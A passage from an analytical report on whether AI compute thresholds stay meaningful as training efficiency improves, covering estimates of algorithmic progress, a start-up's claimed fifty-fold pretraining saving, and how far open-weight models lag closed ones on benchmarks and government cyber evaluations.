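| 2 | 2.3 × 10^28 | 9 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10^29 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

Suppose some dangerous skill takes 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP to train with the methods of year 0. The scaling leader reaches it after about 1.2 years, in a run of about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, seven times California's threshold. The smaller developer, still using 10^25 FLOP, reaches it after about 5.1 years, so everyone else has almost four years after the leader's run to prepare.

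If the leader stops scaling, it takes three years to reach the skill but still gets there first, so the relative claim holds. The fixed-line claim fails, because the leader's run is no larger than 10^26 FLOP and California's definition covers only models trained with more than that. The harm claim is weaker, because the smaller developer reaches the skill on the same date as before, which leaves only about two years to prepare.

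The leader could also use the whole efficiency gain to shrink its training run to a third of its previous size each year. Its effective compute would then never rise, so the smaller developer would catch up after about two years and eventually reach the dangerous skill first. In this example, better methods undermine the relative claim only if leaders respond by shrinking their runs until they are no longer the largest.

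### Why cheaper training may lead to more spending

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that better training methods will probably lead AI companies to spend more on compute. Many commentators predicted that companies would need fewer chips when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. But better methods make a large run more profitable because the same compute yields a better model. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers buy more of them, especially where AI can replace something else they pay for, such as human labor. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods. If it is above one, a fall in the price of AI raises the share of all spending that goes to AI.

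*Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives another reason to expect large returns on compute. A company has to train a model only once but can then run as many copies as its chips allow. If the company doubles its compute for both training and running models, it can run twice as many copies, and each copy also makes better use of the chips it runs on. If the extra training makes each copy 20% more productive, for example, doubling compute raises total output to 2.4 times its previous level.

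Cheaper computing has not always increased computing's share of the economy. According to Epoch AI's essay, the cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000, then declined as a share of the economy, perhaps because most customers already had what they needed. Epoch AI accepts that AI could follow the same pattern if progress stalled at roughly the level of chatbots, but expects systems that automate much more work to keep demand growing. So far, spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold while methods improved. This shows that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending, but not that they caused the increase, since enthusiasm about AI could have driven both the spending and the better methods.

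This argument also falls short of what defenders of thresholds need, because it concerns total spending on compute. A company can put more money into experiments or into serving customers while its largest training run stays the same size. Erdil himself reported in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and that the leading models after it had roughly a tenth as many. A smaller model does not require a smaller run, since training it on ten times as much text would make up the difference. But the largest runs can evidently stop growing for a while even as spending booms, as they did at OpenAI with GPT-5.

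### Whether large runs benefit most from better methods

The worked example assumes that a new method helps every developer by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that larger runs gain more. The paper set out to explain an estimate that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024).

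Their first experiments used a small version of the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They replaced its components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the newer components and the move from an older architecture called the LSTM made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the individual gains. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements they did not test still left the total gain below 100 times.

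So they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much, because the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale they use for 2023, gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to Transformers.

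A second change added more at large scale. Developers following an early scaling law had been training their big models on too little text. A later analysis, known as Chinchilla after one of its models, found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction had raised efficiency by a factor of 3.7 by 2023, and the remaining changes in their reconstruction by a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together with the first change, these gains come to roughly 3,400 times (their own total is 3,360), and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, they think the gain over the decade may have been only about 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware.

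If this is right, the example above overstated the smaller developer's gain, which would be less than threefold a year from the same discoveries. The smaller developer would also be less likely to make those discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that researchers would have to test such a method at many scales to learn how much it helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, which have some of the largest compute budgets.

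But the evidence has serious weaknesses. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale they are meant to explain, and that they leave out improvements in data. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation for a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Ho and colleagues found negligible changes in how steeply loss falls with compute when they analyzed results from published models. Gundlach and colleagues studied innovations only up to 2023, so their results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

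Even if the pattern is real, it may be a consequence of past scaling and not a fixed property of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) first gives an extreme version of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A = 10 and T = 5, capability is 25. Doubling A leaves capability at 25 because the developer lacks the compute to exploit better algorithms, but doubling T raises it to 100. The paper also suggests another explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If growth stopped, they might put more effort into methods that work at modest scale, and smaller developers would gain more. Scale dependence would then strengthen the defence only while leaders kept scaling.

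### Diminishing returns

The most direct challenge accepts that the leader keeps scaling and holds that its advantage shrinks anyway. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose budget keeps growing with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model. Both start at a time when $1,000 was enough for a leading model, which the paper puts in 2017. Loss depends on effective compute, C, according to a scaling law:

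loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. Each year hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and methods become 2.8 times as efficient, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9 times. The leader also raises its spending 3.57 times a year, which brings its growth to 14 times. At the start, $1,000 buys about 10^20 FLOP and both models are about 0.85 above the floor. After t years the gap between them is:

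gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap between the two developers' models peaks after about 3.3 years, when the leader's is 0.22 above the floor and the meek developer's is 0.42 above it. After ten years the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much on a model as the meek developer, but the gap has fallen from 0.20 to 0.09. By then both models are so close to the floor that extra compute can bring them little closer. In one variant the leader's scaling slows or halts after five years, but this hardly affects the gap.

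Real models only partly fit this picture. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that on one knowledge test, the best models within a fixed price range had been catching up with the best models overall. When they compared models by size instead, the gap looked steady or growing, but they call those data inconclusive. They also doubt that their model covers reinforcement learning and synthetic data, because AI systems trained that way can learn skills beyond predicting human text.

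In the equations of "Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth", the largest run always has the lowest loss, so a developer with a small compute budget never overtakes the leader. The claim that the most dangerous systems come from the largest runs therefore still holds as a ranking, but a ranking is little use to a regulator if models below the compute threshold are almost as capable as those above it.

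Defenders can reply that loss is the wrong thing to compare. In the essay that accompanied OpenAI's loss curves, Jakub Pachocki wrote that nobody knows where the floor is, but that near it "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence". He reports that when OpenAI moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, against 0.91 for GPT-4, the new model began solving open problems in mathematics. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor on that scale were 0.60. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would then remove about half of the loss above the floor. Removing half of the remainder would take the model only to 0.68, which looks like a smaller step on a graph but is about the same proportional reduction.

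*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that whether a gap closes can depend on how it is measured. On any measure with a maximum, such as a test score out of 100, the leader and the meek developer must converge in the long run. On a measure without a maximum, the gap can last or grow. For most such measures, it closes only if performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

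The two kinds of measure can describe the same skill. If a task consists of many steps and a model fails at each with probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Suppose a smaller developer's model fails on 2% of steps and the leader's on 1%. The smaller developer's model can then manage about 35 steps and the leader's about 69. Some years later the failure rates are 0.2% and 0.05%. The gap between them has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.15, but the models can now manage about 350 and 1,400 steps.

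For dangerous capabilities, both measures can matter. Fogelson and colleagues note that some harms depend mostly on whether a model crosses a set level, such as being able to guide a novice through key steps in making a weapon. Extra skill above that level adds little, and smaller developers will eventually reach it. Other harms have no obvious maximum or depend on staying ahead of an opponent. For example, a more capable model might let an attacker hit more targets or adapt faster to their defences. Pachocki's remark, if it is right, supports the claim that new dangers appear first at the frontier. But it is a prediction, and even if it holds, older dangers can still spread, because a smaller developer that later reaches the same loss should get much the same abilities from pretraining.

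### What reinvestment requires

A larger training run has to earn more than it costs. Fogelson and colleagues write that revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify more compute, and that the compute gap between leaders and others could shrink if revenue stopped keeping up. That could happen first in tasks where models are already good enough. A cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so few people would pay for a much larger chess program. A larger run also has to be a better use of the chips than the alternatives, and in 2025 OpenAI got more from improving its post-training.

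Developers could run short of data even if additional compute kept improving performance. The Chinchilla rule calls for ten times the text when compute grows a hundredfold, so a run with 100 times the compute of Llama 3.1's and the same ratio of text to parameters would need about 156 trillion tokens. Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that developers could exhaust high-quality text by 2026 if the trend continued, but add that better algorithms reduce the data needed as well as the compute. Developers can also generate their own data, but the scaling laws were not fitted to runs that depend heavily on such data.

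Epoch AI estimates that leading developers have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on the current trend developers will reach that limit around 2027. Further growth would have to come from using more chips at once or faster ones. Training competes with customer use for that hardware, and a May 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

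Fivefold annual growth in training compute also quickly becomes expensive. At the optimistic chip price used by Heim and Koessler, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $700 million. After three more years of fivefold growth, with hardware becoming 1.4 times cheaper each year, the final run alone would cost about $32 billion. That is most of what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Leading developers can afford some further growth, but not at this pace for long unless their revenue grows almost as fast.

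Finally, the new methods have to work in the largest runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates advances that help at every scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. Both kinds support the defence, or at least don't weaken it. A method that helps small runs but not large ones is a problem for the defence, because it produces an access effect without a performance effect. If all progress took this form and the leader still scaled its compute fivefold a year, a developer with fixed compute would need efficiency gains of more than fivefold a year to close the gap. If the leader had stopped scaling, any efficiency gain would narrow the gap.

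## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The examples so far have assumed that training methods become three times as efficient each year, but published estimates go much higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a range of 3x to 60x a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability. The compute needed for a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would fall to 10^25 FLOP in about two years at 3x, and in less than seven months at 60x.

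These estimates differ partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean two things. One is how much better methods improve the best models at a given level of compute. The other, catch-up progress, is how soon other developers can match an existing model with less compute. Catch-up progress can be faster because followers can train on the stronger model's outputs and already know that the goal is achievable. It also determines how long a fixed compute threshold keeps covering a dangerous capability.

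### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

Researchers can't measure the efficiency of training methods directly. They collect models with known release dates, training compute and scores, work out how much of the improvement extra compute should have produced, and credit the rest to better methods. If they underestimate how much compute helps, they will overestimate progress in methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this approach to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that labor and capital don't account for.

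The estimate of about 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 2012 to 2023 and uses more than 200 evaluations of language models on two collections of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. What it holds constant is the loss on that text. It starts from a scaling law:

loss = floor + a / N^p + b / D^q

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* then replaces N and D with an effective model size and an effective amount of data, which grow by a constant percentage each year even if the actual numbers stay the same. If effective model size grows 1.4-fold a year and effective data twofold, for example, a developer can reach last year's loss with 1/1.4 of the parameters and half the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters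 times tokens, so it falls to 1/2.8 of last year's amount. The paper's actual estimate is close to this, with the compute needed for a given loss halving about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a reduction of between 5.3x and 1.8x a year.

This estimate covers only pretraining, and it treats all developers at a given date as equally efficient. Treating them this way is a serious problem if the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, because the effects of compute and methods then can't be separated in the data. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the confidence interval widened to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

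Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about 6x a year. They held benchmark performance constant instead of loss, and combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. The ECI uses the same approach. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises when the natural logarithm of compute rises by one, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in method. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore have kept its capability constant while lowering the natural logarithm of its compute by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, each year, which is about a sixfold cut in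 compute.

The weak point of the estimate is the slope, k, which comes from twelve models by one company. The slope from Llama 2 gives a rate of 4x a year, which could be as low as 1x, meaning no progress. The slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20x, which could be as high as 50x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also left out distilled models, because the final training run accounts for only part of the compute behind them. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring the effect of compute, but it makes the result less useful for estimating how fast followers catch up, since followers do use distillation.

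MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, measures catch-up more directly. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each score level, in steps of five points, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. He then fitted a line to their compute over time and used its slope to calculate the yearly fall. The median fall across all levels was 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57x, which he rounds to 60x. His overall estimate, which also takes other research into account, was 20x, with an 80% confidence interval from 2x to 200x.

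Most of these lines pass through only two to eight models, so a single odd model can change the result a lot. At 45 points, the compute needed seems to fall 30,000-fold a year. That line starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. xAI had used more compute than the best available methods required, so the drop doesn't mean that methods improved that much in a week. When a critic argued that the results depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, Scher removed both, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x.

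The three lines in Scher's data that cover more than two years look steadier. They give 16x a year at 5 points, 11x at 15 points and 8.6x at 20 points. The line at 20 points is probably the most reliable, because it includes the most models and begins with GPT-4, which was probably the first model to reach that level. Earlier models that are missing from the data may have reached the lower levels. This suggests that catch-up ran at around 10x a year in that period, not 60x.

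The critic and Scher also made similar predictions. Of the models that scored 65 in September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had used the least compute, about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that the same score would take 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP a year later, a 20x fall, and the critic predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13x fall. Testing these predictions would require the 2025 version of the index, and Scher expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change.

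Scher's method has other biases. Developers may have trained newer models to do well on these particular benchmarks, which makes them look more efficient than they are. The compute estimates mostly leave out post-training, and the method doesn't count inference compute. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it generates so many more tokens while reasoning that it costs more to run. Scher doesn't think this matters much for catastrophic risk, because the cost of running a model for a single dangerous task is usually small.

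### Why the estimates disagree

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide a new estimate and show how much it depends on the method. They collected training compute figures and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then separated the effect of compute from those of the release period, the developer and the individual model.

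Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period. The midpoints of those parts are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year. Mertens and colleagues also looked at the compute used by the smallest model that could reach a fixed, low score. It fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. If those falls took about two years, they amount to about 7x and 90x a year, so a single dataset can produce most of the published range of estimates.

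The larger figures come from tracking the smallest successful model at each date, which benefits from more than shared progress. Its developer may be unusually efficient, or may have specialised the model in what the test measures. The compute estimate may also be wrong. An unusually efficient developer matters for a compute threshold, because one is enough to train a dangerous model below the threshold. Test-specific training and faulty compute estimates should be excluded, but nobody has worked out how much of the 8,000-fold fall they explain.

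The estimated fall in compute also depends on the level of capability. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that an earlier estimate for image classifiers could vary about tenfold depending on whether researchers chose an easy or a hard target. Older methods can often reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. Older methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or might never reach it.

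The measured rate may similarly depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that Transformers gain more over older architectures at larger scale. They point out that the measured rate then depends on the baseline method, so progress can look exponential against one baseline and nonexistent against another. Training runs grew about fourfold a year over the same period, so some of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may come from using a few older discoveries at increasing scale. Epoch AI calculates that the Gundlach results imply a gain of only about 2.2x a year at 10^23 FLOP, although that figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

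Better data can reduce training compute in a very different way from better algorithms. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of its parent model's performance while taking about 3% as much compute to train. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction in one step, not counting the compute used to train the parent model. A study that includes such models will find faster progress than one that leaves them out, and both findings can be correct because they measure different things.

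Epoch AI's review of the evidence estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. Its author stresses that this is a rough guess. Comparing two OpenAI models implies a slower fall of 2x to 5x a year, since gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a standard knowledge test with about the same training compute. Epoch AI is also uneasy about the 10x figure because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Changes in architecture alone can't easily explain a gain that large.

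Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets a lower rate of about 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. The main input is the fall in inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, which is about 3.2x a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This differs from the fall in training compute, because a developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model without reducing the compute needed to train it, and sometimes uses more training compute to do so. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also lists a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has better access to the relevant data than any of these researchers.

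For a follower that can use distillation and any other published method, a fall of around 10x a year in the compute needed seems a reasonable central guess, with 3x as a slow case. The 60x figure relies too heavily on steep trend lines that cover less than a year to be treated as a lasting rate. None of these estimates measures the compute needed for a dangerous skill such as finding software vulnerabilities, so applying them to one assumes that the compute it needs falls as fast as the compute needed for general capability.

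### From a yearly rate to a date

Suppose a developer first reaches some capability with C FLOP, and training methods become e times as efficient each year. (Here e is that yearly factor, such as 3, and not the mathematical constant 2.718.) After one year the capability takes C/e FLOP, after two years C/e^2, and after t years C/e^t. A developer with a fixed budget of B FLOP can reach it once C/e^t has fallen to B. Solving for t gives:

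t = ln(C / B) / ln(e)

The table shows how many years a developer with a given budget would have to wait to reach a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP. The calculation is the same as the one for how long a legal threshold lasts, with the developer's budget in place of the threshold.

| Follower's budget | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
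| 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

If efficiency improves by 10x a year, matching a run that costs $70 million at the optimistic chip price Heim and Koessler used would cost $70,000 three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. But the bottom row is the least certain. The fall from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP would take almost nine years at 2.2x a year, Epoch AI's figure for runs of 10^23 FLOP, and would never happen at 1x a year, the low end of the range from Ho and colleagues.

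Followers' budgets also grow. Suppose that when the leader first reaches the capability, a follower can afford 1/k as much compute, and that this budget grows g-fold a year along with the leader's. After t years, the follower has (C/k) × g^t FLOP and needs C/e^t. The two are equal when (g × e)^t = k, so:

t = ln(k) / ln(g × e)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute at about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models. If a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute (k = 10), its compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency triples each year, it matches the leader's original result after ln(10) / ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about ten months. If the leader used 10^26 FLOP, the follower would need about 3.9 × 10^25. Without budget growth, the follower would take 2.1 years. As in the earlier example, reinvestment by the leader doesn't change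 when the follower reaches that result.

Both formulas assume that everyone gets new methods at once, but in practice developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some are up to 61 times more efficient than others, at least among smaller models. (Microsoft is the most efficient in their data, but its Phi models relied heavily on synthetic data, so some of its advantage may come from the compute other models used to produce that data.) Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into test scores 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

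One can allow for this by supposing that the follower's methods need m times as much compute as the leader's:

t = ln(m × C / B) / ln(e)

If m is 4 and the compute needed falls 3x a year, the wait for a 10^25 budget grows from 2.1 years to 3.4. But m can be less than one. If the first developer to reach a capability was wasteful, a more efficient competitor may need much less compute from the start, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did compared with Grok 3. So the formulas work best when C is the least compute that could have achieved the capability at the time, which may be far less than the first developer used.

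The formulas also treat e as constant over time and across scales, and they give only the date when a follower could afford the training run. The follower would still need suitable data and people who can do the work, so the lag between leading and open-weight models reflects data and expertise as well as efficiency.

### Magic's claim of a fifty-fold saving

In September 2026 Magic, a start-up that wants to build AI systems for coding and AI research, reported a compute saving far larger than a normal year's progress. According to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic's model matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro (the version after pretraining and before post-training) with about 50 times less compute. Magic says the training run cost about $0.5 million.

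The stated amount of compute is plausible. The AI bench's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token. It also reposts DeepSeek's abstract, which gives the pretraining data as more than 32 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A fiftieth of that is about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, not far from the compute Magic says its run used, around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

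Magic compared the models by their loss on text it had left out of its training data. The text included Magic's own code and private code from other start-ups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. Magic removed any document that shared a 96-character passage with the training data or was otherwise too similar to it. It measured loss in bits per byte so that models that split text into tokens differently could be compared fairly. It then trained models at several sizes, from roughly 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, fitted a curve through their losses, and used the curve to estimate how much compute its recipe needed to match each open-weight model. The table shows how many times less compute this was than the open-weight model used.

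| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48x | 31x | 47x |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45x | 41x | 35x |
| Computer science papers | 120x | 108x | 69x |
| Engineering papers | 48x | 49x | 38x |
| Physics papers | 29x | 29x | 24x |
| Mathematics papers | 21x | 16x | 22x |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | 127x | 58x | 15x |

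The saving varies more than eightfold across these comparisons. It is especially large for computer science papers, which are close to the work Magic wants its models to do. Magic says it gave less priority to areas such as local news, sport and facts about notable people. A developer that uses more code and research in its training data can get a lower loss on those subjects with less compute, but do worse on others. Some of the fifty-fold saving may therefore come from specialisation, which would still matter for a dangerous skill that depends on code.

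The solutions to mathematics problems are the least convincing test, because another AI model, Kimi K3, wrote them. If Magic trained on a lot of similar machine-written text, its model could be good at predicting that style without being better at mathematics. The compute figures also leave out any compute used to produce or filter the data, because they come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

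Magic designed and ran these tests itself, and it has a commercial interest in showing that a company without a huge number of chips can compete. To check the comparison, it ran its competitors' open-weight models in two software systems and found faults in some configurations. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, also checked the probabilities that those models assigned to the text. But Magic reports no outside check of its own losses, its compute totals or the separation between its training and test data.

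A low loss also doesn't show that a finished model would be equally good at writing or attacking software. DeepSeek put its base model through extensive post-training, which Magic's result doesn't include. If Magic's advantage carried over, a small developer could start post-training from a much stronger model than its compute would suggest. Finding out would require running comparable post-training on both models and testing the results.

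The comparison also leaves out the leading closed models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their base models. Magic cites evidence that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. If those gains applied equally to private code, Magic's 31x advantage over Kimi K2 would be about 12x over Kimi K3 and 9x over Muse Spark, and it could be smaller still over the most efficient closed models.

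Magic's result looks more like the gap between developers that Mertens and colleagues measured than like industry-wide progress, and it doesn't imply that methods improve fifty-fold a year. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, less than five months before Magic's announcement, so treating the gap as industry-wide progress over that time would give an absurd rate of about 30,000x a year. Magic attributes its gains to dozens of changes to the architecture, training objective, optimizer and data, built up since its early attempts at scaling in late 2024. Other companies can't close the gap until they learn or rediscover these methods.

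Even if the claim is correct, it does not show a capability dropping below a legal threshold, because by the calculation above, DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining was already just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and far below California's. But it would mean that a developer can match a large open-weight base model with about a fiftieth of the compute that the European threshold allows. If the same recipe keeps its advantage in larger runs, Magic could train a considerably stronger model without crossing either threshold. Its largest reported run, about ten times the size of the one that matched DeepSeek, had a lower loss than every open-weight base model Magic tested.

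## Followers, open-weight models and distillation

A follower needs more than compute to match the leader, so researchers also measure the lag directly by comparing released models. Open-weight models suit this best because their developers publish the trained parameters, which lets anyone test them. The developers often also report the number of parameters and training tokens, which is enough to estimate the compute used in training.

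### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on the ECI by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. In the later period, the open models were about 8 points behind, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Epoch counts the open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations, which is a lenient test. If the open model's central estimate must be higher, the lag is six months.

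The measured lag also depends on the benchmark, even for a single model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level in cyber skills with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

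In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a compiled program does. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

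AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

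Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, overtook GLM-5.2 in July. In joint tests, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average and completed the attack in one of ten tries. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best US models 28.5. The agencies also gave the models 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best US models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, on an average of 20 of them, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

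Later measurements are in the same range. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, by then the top open model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. On December 3, Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier in benchmark scores and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

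Open models used to lag further behind closed ones. It took more than a year for an open model, Meta's largest Llama 3, to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* The lag has shown no clear trend since 2025, growing slightly on the ECI and shrinking on AISI's cyber tasks.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models, calculates that they trail closed models by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would draw level in about eleven months. But a developer that relies on copying can't overtake the models it copies, so open models' progress would have to slow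 unless their developers made enough discoveries of their own.

### Whether benchmarks understate the gap

Public comparisons probably understate how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores, and that the leading closed companies do not always release their most capable models. A follower that is four months behind the best public model may therefore be further behind the best one that exists. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi treated the model's benchmark scores as a ceiling on how good it was and struggled to find a niche for it in everyday use.

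Some evidence points the other way. AISI did not tune its test setup to get the most out of open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, considered GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue soar. A model that is unreliable in an office may also be good enough for a criminal, who can discard failed attempts and use the one that works. Kimi K3's one success in ten tries at the simulated network could be enough for that purpose.

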